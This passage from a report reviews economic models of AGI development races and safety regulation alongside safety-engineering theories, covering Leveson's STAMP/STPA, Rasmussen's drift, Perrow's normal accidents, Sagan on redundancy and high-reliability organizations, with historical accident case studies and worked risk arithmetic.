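*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety, so the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good, because it would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway and may as well try to win.

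If every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both speed and safety. In that case, a limit on compute could make AI less safe.

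According to the same account, if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response in the main scenario. If one of three laboratories slows to the common pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve.

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm chooses only how fast to develop AI. The safety threshold rises regardless of what the firms do, so they cannot buy safety. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, the hazard rate is positive and can increase as capability moves further above it. A firm's safety effort consists of developing more slowly to stay close to the threshold.

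A higher risk of disaster can lead the firms in this game to develop more safely, because a disaster ends both firms' profits. In one example, a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's. The threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development, and the hazard rate is constant above it. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they might settle into either racing or pacing. Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by pausing briefly even if its rival kept racing. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

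*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats safety progress as exogenous. In its model, developers become safer by waiting longer before deployment, and they all learn at the same fixed rate. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation and sketches an alternative in which investment in safety research speeds up learning, with diminishing returns.

Other models concern ordinary harms and follow a product through its supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes one company that makes a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A single number represents the product's safety, covering everything from physical injury to damage to civil liberties. Each company pays more for each additional unit of safety it adds.

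A minimum standard for the adapting company can make the product less safe. Suppose each company earns $1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays, in dollars, half the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of $1.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the adapting company to bring the product's safety to at least 1.6. If the model's maker adds nothing, the adapting company must add all 1.6 units. The maker's profit then rises to $1.60, while the adapting company's falls to $0.32, which is still enough to keep it in business. The product's safety drops from 2 to 1.6. A standard that covers both companies can avoid this problem.

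Tsoy studies a similar supply chain but does not find this effect. In Tsoy's model, the expected cost of accidents is proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the effective number of data points used for safety training. This has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's security functions. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the data halves the cost. When the AI model's maker invests less in safety, the companies that use the model invest more, and a minimum standard never lowers total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In these models, whether a weak safety rule can backfire depends on assumptions that neither paper tests against data.

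### Where the models stand on the disputed claims

All of these models treat safety as an input, but they don't rely equally on the four disputed claims. Whether safety lasts matters only in models that follow events over time. Armstrong and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues, and Tsoy let each developer choose its safety effort once, so their models have no later period in which protection could decay.

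| Model | One number sums up safety effort | More effort lowers risk | Same effort gives same risk in any organization | Safety lasts | Limits the authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, level of precaution | Yes | Yes | Does not arise | The model omits differences in enmity, uncertainty about safety levels and gradual changes in behavior |
| Jensen and colleagues | Yes, safety compute | Yes, if performance stays the same | Only if developers are equally productive | Does not arise | Compute is the only input; evidence on safety scaling is thin; tests cover a finite set of cases |
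| Jones | Yes, money | Yes, down to a fixed minimum | Yes, one formula covers all spending | Yes, for the ten-year period | The size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending are very uncertain |
| Gan | Partly, since time also adds knowledge | Yes, if the pace of research stays the same | Yes | Yes | Research shares stay constant; safety learning does not grow with total compute; the inputs are illustrative |
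| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, a threshold that firms cannot change | Yes, a higher threshold lowers risk | Yes, one threshold covers both firms | Yes | Firms count only their own lost profits, not the wider harm to society |
| Tsoy | Yes, data points | Yes | Yes for the companies using the model, which are identical | Does not arise | The model excludes catastrophes and assumes perfect enforcement |

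## Leveson's view that safety is a matter of control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson proposes a mechanism by which safety effort prevents catastrophes, which the risk functions in the last section leave out. She argues that accidents happen when the people and machines responsible for a system fail to keep its behavior within safe limits. She calls this theory STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). If the theory is right, safety spending reduces risk only by improving control of the system.

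### Constraints, controllers and feedback

A *safety constraint* is a limit on how a system may behave. It is usually the reverse of a hazard. If the hazard is that two aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.

Some designs enforce a constraint without anyone having to act. Old railway signals, for example, had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if its cable broke. Other designs need someone or something to detect a danger, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before a loss occurs. An error at any of these stages can make the protection fail.

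The person or machine that does this work is a *controller*. A controller needs four things:

- a goal, such as keeping a chemical reactor below a certain temperature
- a way to affect the process, such as a valve that lets in cooling water
- a *process model*, which represents the current state of the process and how it will respond
- feedback, such as temperature readings, that keeps the process model accurate.

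A human controller's process model is their understanding of the situation, and many accidents happen because it is wrong. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators saw an indicator that showed only that power had reached a valve and wrongly concluded that the valve had moved.

Most controllers are supervised by other controllers. On an airliner, computers move the control surfaces and pilots supervise the computers. Air traffic controllers direct the pilots, managers set the airline's procedures, and a regulator sets rules for the airline. Instructions and resources pass down this hierarchy, while measurements and reports pass up. This arrangement is the *safety control structure*. It also includes the manufacturer, because pilots need to know how the designers assumed people would fly the aircraft, and designers need to know how it behaves in service.

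Engineers draw the control structure as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn in their handbook against reading too much into the arrows. An arrow from a manager to an operator means that the manager can send an instruction, but the operator may not receive or obey it.

### Accidents in which every part works

STAMP is most useful for explaining accidents in which no component fails. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. After landing, jet aircraft slow down using thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reversers are dangerous in the air, so the control system blocked them until switches detected weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and raised the engine power to stop sooner. Because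 the reversers were still blocked, the extra power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

The control system followed its rule, and the pilots did what would normally have worked. But their process models disagreed. The control system treated the aircraft as still in the air, while the pilots believed the reversers were slowing it down. More reliable switches of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the problem was using weight on the wheels to detect a landing.

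The same thing can happen with much simpler technology. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off. The ferry system stopped running until tow trucks arrived.

### STPA, applied to a train door

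STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems before they cause an accident. It is a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a hazardous state. A simplified analysis of automatic train doors can illustrate its four steps.

**Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is death or injury to passengers. The hazards include doors that open while the train is moving or is not at a platform, doors that close on somebody, and doors that trap passengers during an emergency. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. Two constraints conflict, because the doors must stay shut away from a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. The designers could resolve this by allowing emergency opening anywhere, but only once the train has stopped.

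The second step is to draw the control structure. A computer sends the door motors commands to open or close. It receives feedback about wheel speed, door position and whether the train is at a platform. The driver can override the computer in an emergency. The railway's managers, who are above the driver, set the timetable and receive incident reports.

**Step 3: look for unsafe control actions.** A control action, such as a command to open the doors, can be unsafe in four ways.

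| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it when it is needed | The computer does not open the doors of a stopped train during a fire |
| The controller provides it when it is dangerous | The computer opens the doors between stations when there is no emergency |
| The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer opens the doors just before the train stops at a platform |
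| The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long | The computer keeps pushing the doors shut after they touch a passenger |

**Step 4: explain how each unsafe action could happen.** Suppose there are wet leaves on the rails, and the wheels lock and slide when the driver brakes. The sensor correctly reports that the wheels have stopped turning, so the computer's process model shows a stationary train. The computer opens the doors while the train is still sliding along the platform. Analysts also look for cases in which the computer gives the right command but the doors do not respond.

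The railway could prevent the sliding accident by fitting a sensor that measures speed over the ground, or by programming the computer to wait five seconds after the wheels stop. The delay needs no new equipment, but it adds five seconds to every stop. If the trains start running late, a manager might cut the delay to two seconds, and on most days nothing would go wrong.

### Drift toward the edge of safe operation

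In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained why organizations tend to make changes like this. He pictured work as having three boundaries. An organization that crosses the first loses too much money to survive, one that crosses the second gives people more work than they can manage, and one that crosses the third operates unsafely. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary.

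People notice costs and effort every day, but they often cannot see where the safety boundary is. They may learn nothing even when they cross it, because most unsafe acts do not cause an accident. Leveson observes that when people skip a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe.

Rasmussen's analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, shows how several such changes can combine. The ferry was not on its usual route, and the loading ramp at Zeebrugge was too low for its upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to check the doors, but he had left for the wheelhouse early to keep the ferry on schedule, which was common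 practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he assumed they were shut. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived safely.

Different people had designed the ship, chosen the route, set the timetable and settled the crew's routines, and none of them could easily see how their decisions would combine.

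Drift can also occur when nobody is trying to save money. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi aircraft. The operation had run for more than three years without an accident, but the Army's and Air Force's procedures had diverged. For at least two years, the Army's helicopter crews had received a version of the daily flight orders that omitted a change to the identification codes. Commanders had also abolished the post responsible for coordinating the two services without replacing it.

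Information about the helicopters' flights was available at the fighters' base. Officers from the F-16 squadrons collected it because their pilots often flew low enough to meet helicopters, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not collect it. Doing so would have cost almost nothing, so the gap would not have shown up in any safety budget. But many other things went wrong that day, and nobody can be sure that this information alone would have saved the helicopters.

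These cases count against the claim that safety, once bought, stays bought. The ferry company still had bow doors and crew members who were supposed to close them, but it had lost the routine that connected the two. Something similar happens in hospitals after they have paid for safety measures. According to Leveson, outpatient surgical units have added checklists, pauses before procedures and minimum staffing levels, but doctors and nurses often waive these measures because they slow the work down.

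*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to cause it. But neither the simulation nor the accident investigations show how common drift is in real organizations or how fast protection usually decays.

*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, recommends guarding against drift by recording the assumptions behind each safety decision, so that engineers can check them before changing anything. On the railway, a manager who read in the record that the five-second delay protects passengers when the wheels slide would have a reason not to shorten it.

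### Where money enters

Control costs money, but Leveson argues that the timing of safety work and the quality of the design matter more than total spending. In *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), an article for a NASA magazine, she writes that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while choosing the concept, requirements and overall architecture. The usual alternative is to finish the design, then look for hazards and add protective equipment. She says this approach is generally more expensive and less effective.

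Leveson describes how safety work goes wrong when it is done late. Safety engineers study the design while other engineers are already committing to it. By the time the safety engineers report a problem, starting again would cost too much. The designers can only defend what they have, so the review becomes an argument about whether the problem is serious. If the designers lose the argument, they patch the design. She also criticizes safety work that produces a lot of paperwork without changing the design, which one engineer called "cosmetic system safety".

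The early American missile programs showed the danger of neglecting the whole system. Each engineer developing the Atlas missile in the 1950s was responsible for the reliability of a particular part, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. Investigators traced many of the early losses to design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon system with a formal safety program written into its contract.

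The 70 to 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. *Engineering a Safer World* gives a similar range, 70 to 80 percent, for the most critical decisions and attributes it to two other writers. Both figures count decisions, so they do not measure how much risk each decision removes or how much a later correction would cost. Rajabali Nejad, in *Safety by Design*, likewise reports that early choices often last for a whole project and that poor ones add to its costs, but he draws on his experience teaching design engineers. The argument is plausible for a ship or an aircraft, where changing the design means rebuilding the product. It should be weaker for products that are cheap to change after release.

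The reduced-form defence can account for timing, since the best plan for a given sum might well spend most of it on early design. But timing makes a real company's safety budget even harder to interpret. A company that patches a dangerous design may spend more than one that chose a safer design at the start, so a large safety budget could be a sign of danger.

Money can also weaken control when it rewards the wrong thing. Leveson describes programs that rewarded groups of workers for having the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased. Workers had hidden the minor incidents, so there was less feedback, and nobody investigated those incidents or fixed their causes.

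### How STPA compares with older methods

STPA is an alternative to two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and work out what each failure would lead to. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, especially causes that involved software or did not involve a failure. They say that in some comparisons, an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing about it, and only STPA identified its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money. Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* describes methods based on systems theory as "orders of magnitude less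 expensive".

Other researchers have found smaller advantages. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The three methods did not differ significantly in how applicable or understandable the students found them. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA and STPA to one car's forward collision-avoidance system and found similar results.

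These studies are small, and experienced engineers might work faster than students, but they don't support the claim of enormous savings. They also measure only what analysts find on paper. A longer list of possible causes is useful only if engineers act on it, and neither study tested whether STPA leads to fewer accidents.

### Objections to the control view

Economists are likely to object that STPA does not produce probabilities. Under the model of care from earlier in this report, the railway needs to estimate how much a ground-speed sensor would reduce the risk to decide whether it is worth its price. Analysts using STPA consider the worst case, however unlikely. They can rank their findings by the severity of the loss, but two scenarios that could each kill a passenger would rank equally even if one were a thousand times more likely.

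Leveson replies that reliable figures seldom exist when engineers make the most important decisions, and that rough judgments of likelihood are usually good enough for setting priorities. She also argues that calculated probabilities can create false confidence, because they often leave out design errors and bad management. For example, the manufacturer of one type of aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Finally, she argues that engineers who know enough about a design error to calculate its probability should remove it instead.

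That last reply works when the correction is cheap, but it doesn't help a railway choosing between two expensive corrections, or a government deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anyone making those choices relies on a judgment about likelihood, even if they never write down a number.

A different objection is that the results depend heavily on the analyst, who has to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas reply that the method catches many mistakes. For example, an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback should still find the problem in step 4, when the analysis turns to missing or delayed feedback. They also say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This guarantees that every unsafe action will fit one of the types, but an analyst may still fail to think of every situation in which an action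 could be unsafe. An analyst who had never heard of wheels sliding on wet leaves, for instance, could easily miss the accident on the platform.

Critics can also point out that much of the favorable evidence comes from people who developed or teach the method. For example, Leveson and Thomas refer readers who want details of their comparisons to presentations at MIT workshops on STAMP and STPA. Leveson's broader answer is that the industries with the best safety records, such as aviation, design and manage the whole system for safety. That is good evidence for the general approach but weaker evidence for STAMP and STPA, because aviation achieved much of its improvement while engineers still used the older methods that Leveson wants to replace.

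## Normal accident theory and safeguards that add risk

Leveson thinks that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident by designing the entire system for safety. By contrast, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised in 1999) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, and that adding warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident. If he is right, more safety effort does not always lower risk in some systems.

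### Perrow's argument

Perrow summarizes the argument in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. It starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect, so designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes. Safeguards catch most of these failures because designers expected them. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the safeguards do not work against the combination.

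How often this happens depends on *interactive complexity*, which is how much the parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Perrow calls a system like an assembly line "linear" because a breakdown in the middle has no surprising effects near the end. A chemical plant is more complex because it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread in directions its operators don't expect.

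The damage from the combination depends on how *tightly coupled* the system is, meaning how little slack it has. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Someone can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must happen in a fixed order without delay, and operators have few substitutes beyond those the designers provided.

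| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow worries most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, operators will sometimes face a combination of failures they do not understand, and tight coupling means the damage will spread before they can work out what is happening. He calls the result a *system accident*. Such accidents may be very rare, but he calls them "normal" because they are always possible in these systems.

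A small annual risk can make an accident likely in the long run. Suppose 400 plants each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident every year. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 80 percent. But the 1 in 10,000 figure does not come from Perrow's premises. They give a reason to think the risk is above zero, but they do not establish a rate or show that the risk is large.

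### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in its cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it.

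The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the cooling system lost more than a third of its capacity in the first 100 minutes. The operators thought the valve had closed, because the indicator light showed only whether the valve had power. The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open during testing.

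No instrument measured the water around the reactor core. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure, and assumed that a high level there meant the core was covered. The level was high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water to stop the tank from filling completely, as they had been trained to do. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. The release of radiation was small, and people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

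Perrow counts four failures, any one of which the operators could easily have handled if it had happened by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He believes the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realized what was wrong.

The accident fits Perrow's description of how failures combine, but it is weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable. If three of the four failures had happened before, a company that studied earlier incidents might have prevented this one. Perrow agrees that the company did not seem to have tried very hard. He argues that a more careful company would eventually have met some other combination of failures, but no single accident can confirm or refute that claim.

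### Conflicting demands on an organization

Perrow also argues that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, people must respond quickly and in coordination, so a central authority that can see the whole system helps. In a complex system, the operators closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand an unexpected problem, so they need the freedom to use their own judgment. Perrow doubts that an organization can provide both, although other sociologists believe that some well-run hazardous organizations do.

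A missile accident in 1980 illustrates the conflict. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts it in *On the Brink*, his American Scholar review of a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser. At a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, a repairman dropped a socket that pierced a Titan II missile, and fuel sprayed out. The local commander planned to open the silo hatch to release the vapor. Senior officers at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, overruled him because they feared that an explosion would throw the warhead out of the open silo. Two mechanics went in to stop the leak instead. One of them switched on a fan, and a spark ignited the vapor. He died of his injuries, and the explosion threw the warhead out through the closed hatch, though it did not detonate. The local plan might have failed too, but overruling it did not prevent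 the outcome the officers feared.

Perrow concludes that societies should abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind, shrink them, or make them simpler and more loosely coupled. He accepts that this is expensive. Canadian reactors, for example, are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. American power companies enlarged a small naval design to save money. An economist could therefore describe Perrow's remedy as buying safety by giving up output. Perrow disagrees with companies that keep the efficient design and expect extra safeguards to make up for its risks.

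### Three ways that redundancy can backfire

Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned against the simplest response to the September 11 attacks, posting more guards at nuclear sites. He argued that redundancy can backfire through common-cause failures, shirking and riskier behavior.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several safeguards at once. On 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost contact with all three radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. The links followed supposedly independent routes, so their simultaneous failure looked like an attack, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Phillips explains in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* that the routes all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor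 had overheated.

*Shirking* happens when people take less care because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Sagan writes that nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The pilots flew them to Louisiana believing they were conventional weapons, and the aircraft sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the usual armed guards.

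Shirking can cancel the whole benefit of a second check. Suppose one inspector working alone misses 1 percent of errors, while two inspectors who rely on each other each miss 10 percent. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors still get past both, so the second inspector adds nothing. If each misses 15 percent, 2.25 percent get past both, more than twice as many as one careful inspector would miss.

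People may also take greater risks because they feel protected. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan worries that helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer could persuade them to keep large arsenals on high alert. If better technology halves the risk from each weapon but a country puts three times as many on alert, its total risk rises by half. The laboratories in Gan's model also speed up when safety improves, although this offsets only part of the safety gain. This mechanism differs from shirking because the organization gets something in return for the extra risk, such as more weapons ready to fire.

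### When a safeguard causes the accident

A safeguard can also start an accident. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a world war had begun. According to Phillips, the aircraft were starting down the runway when a car from the command centre signalled them to stop.

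Military planners had installed sensors at the radar station in Thule, Greenland, to detect a nuclear explosion, but Sagan writes that the Strategic Air Command also wanted a warning system under its own control. The command kept a B-52 bomber circling over the station so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack. This proved useful in 1961, when the communication links failed and the crew of an orbiting B-52 radioed the radar stations and confirmed that there had been no attack.

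But the bombers carried thermonuclear weapons. On 21 January 1968, one of the bombers caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, and the weapons of the time were not guaranteed to keep this from causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have set off the base's bomb alarm, cut its direct radio link and ended contact with the bomber, which together would have looked like a successful Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had imagined this could happen.

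### The arithmetic of adding safeguards

Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails 1 percent of the time when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. A third such safeguard would reduce this to once in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, such as a loss of electrical power. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each safeguard fails separately with a probability of 0.009. With n safeguards, the probability that they all fail is approximately

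0.001 + 0.009ⁿ.

For two safeguards, this is 0.00108, or about one in 925. A third lowers it only to about one in 1,000, and adding more similar safeguards cannot lower it further.

Common-cause failures alone do not make an extra safeguard harmful, because each added safeguard still slightly lowers the probability of an accident. Risk can rise only if safeguards also cause harm. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* gives the example of aircraft engines. An aircraft with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the aircraft.

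Suppose the plant faces one dangerous disturbance a year, and each safeguard has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing an accident itself. The table shows roughly how many accidents to expect in 100,000 years of operation.

| Number of safeguards | Accidents because all the safeguards fail | Accidents caused by safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 108 | 40 | 148 |
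| 3 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The risk is lowest with two safeguards. A third would prevent about 8 accidents but cause 20. The plant could reduce the risk much more by making its two safeguards more independent, for example by giving each its own power supply. If this cut shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth of the total, the expected number of accidents would fall from 148 to about 60.

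Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms at a site whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. The common-cause failure is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Infiltration increased as the guard force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it. Security improved at first and then declined, which led the managers to hire even more guards. They could avoid the decline by expanding supervision along with the guard force. Neither shirking nor riskier behavior alone made security decline, but shirking wasted money. Under the model's assumptions, doubling a force of 10 guards adds only 10 percent to its strength. Ghaffarzadegan had little real data on guard forces, so the simulation shows that the mechanism could work but not how strong it is.

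An economist can accept all of this and still argue, using the reduced-form defence, that the risk function never rises with the budget. If a plant's operators know that a third safeguard would add risk, they can leave the money unspent, so a larger budget never forces them to accept more risk.

It is hard to know when to stop adding safeguards. In the example, adding the third safeguard causes 12 extra accidents in 100,000 years of operation. Even 400 identical plants would need 250 years to accumulate that much experience, so no manager could find the best number of safeguards by trial and error. A manager could estimate it from the rates of shared failures and of accidents caused by safeguards, but these rates are hard to measure because the events are rare.

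Organizations also have reasons to keep adding safeguards past that point. Sagan argues that leaders add them after an accident partly because they must appear to be doing something, and that departments like safeguards that bring them more staff and money. Subordinates may also hide incidents that would reveal a problem. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana improvised a way to launch their missiles without the usual authorization. This seriously violated the safety rules, and someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it to higher authorities.

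### Objections and replies

Engineers object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only way to improve safety. Dulac and colleagues agree with him that redundancy adds complexity, but they point out that engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts of a system or limit the damage from an accident. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Perrow accepts part of this objection, observing that most systems become more linear over time and that the jet engine is simpler in this sense than the piston engine it replaced. His conclusion is therefore strongest for a system whose owners refuse to give up the efficiency that complexity and tight coupling provide.

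Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a tiny class of accidents and that its concepts are too vague to identify them. Perrow's own judgments support the first point. He says the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Air traffic control illustrates the vagueness. Perrow lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems, but he also says rules on separating aircraft have loosened its coupling. If a theorist can reclassify a system as loosely coupled once it proves safe, no safety record can count against the theory. Perrow replies that researchers can measure both properties, and he cites a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that measured them and supported his theory.

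Hopkins also argues that adding group interests and power to the theory replaces it instead of extending it. This criticism would apply to much of Sagan's work. But the argument that more safeguards may not help doesn't depend on Perrow's categories. The arithmetic above applies to any system in which safeguards share causes of failure and can do harm, whether or not it counts as complex or tightly coupled.

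The airlines' safety record is a harder problem for Perrow. Aircraft are among his examples of complex, tightly coupled systems, yet he acknowledges that the accident rate has fallen and that commercial flying is safer than being at home. His main reply is that even at a lower rate, some crashes will still happen as people fly more, and a few will be inherent in the system. That is consistent with his theory, but it makes "inevitable" much less informative. A government deciding whether to allow a technology needs to know whether to expect an accident every month or every thousand years.

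A good record is also less reassuring in industries where one accident can kill thousands of people. Perrow argues that catastrophes are rare partly because they require bad luck as well as a failure. The chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were out shopping. After the Bhopal disaster in India, the US government counted 17 releases over 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly under different conditions. A plant can therefore avoid a catastrophe for decades without being well protected. Airlines have much better evidence about their safety because they operate so many flights.

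Sagan's nuclear cases also show safeguards working. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* that several accidents nearly caused nuclear explosions, but at least some of the safety systems worked each time. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thinks Sagan overemphasizes the dangers of redundancy. These cases cannot show how often an extra safeguard does more harm than good, because Sagan and Phillips looked for incidents in which something went wrong, and nobody keeps a comparable record of the times a second check caught a mistake.

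## High-reliability organizations and what they cost

Perrow doubted that one organization could combine firm central control with freedom for the people closest to the equipment. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to do both. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them. They used the term *high-reliability organization* for an organization that runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

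The group looked for organizations that could have failed catastrophically many times but had not. They chose American air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They judged each safety record relative to the amount of work done, using measures such as collisions per aircraft movement, because a carrier that rarely flew its aircraft would also have few accidents.

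The Berkeley researchers watched people do their ordinary jobs, much as an anthropologist would, rather than working backwards from a disaster as accident investigators do. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits this approach with reviving research on hazardous organizations.

### What the observers found

La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work, yet worried about becoming complacent. They also found that authority could shift quickly. The Navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can abort a landing, because there is no time to ask an officer.

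Several people often checked the same thing. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, while the officer in charge of flight operations oversaw them. In air traffic control, supervisors and colleagues watched alongside a controller when traffic was heavy. Staff also trained constantly and rehearsed situations they might never meet.

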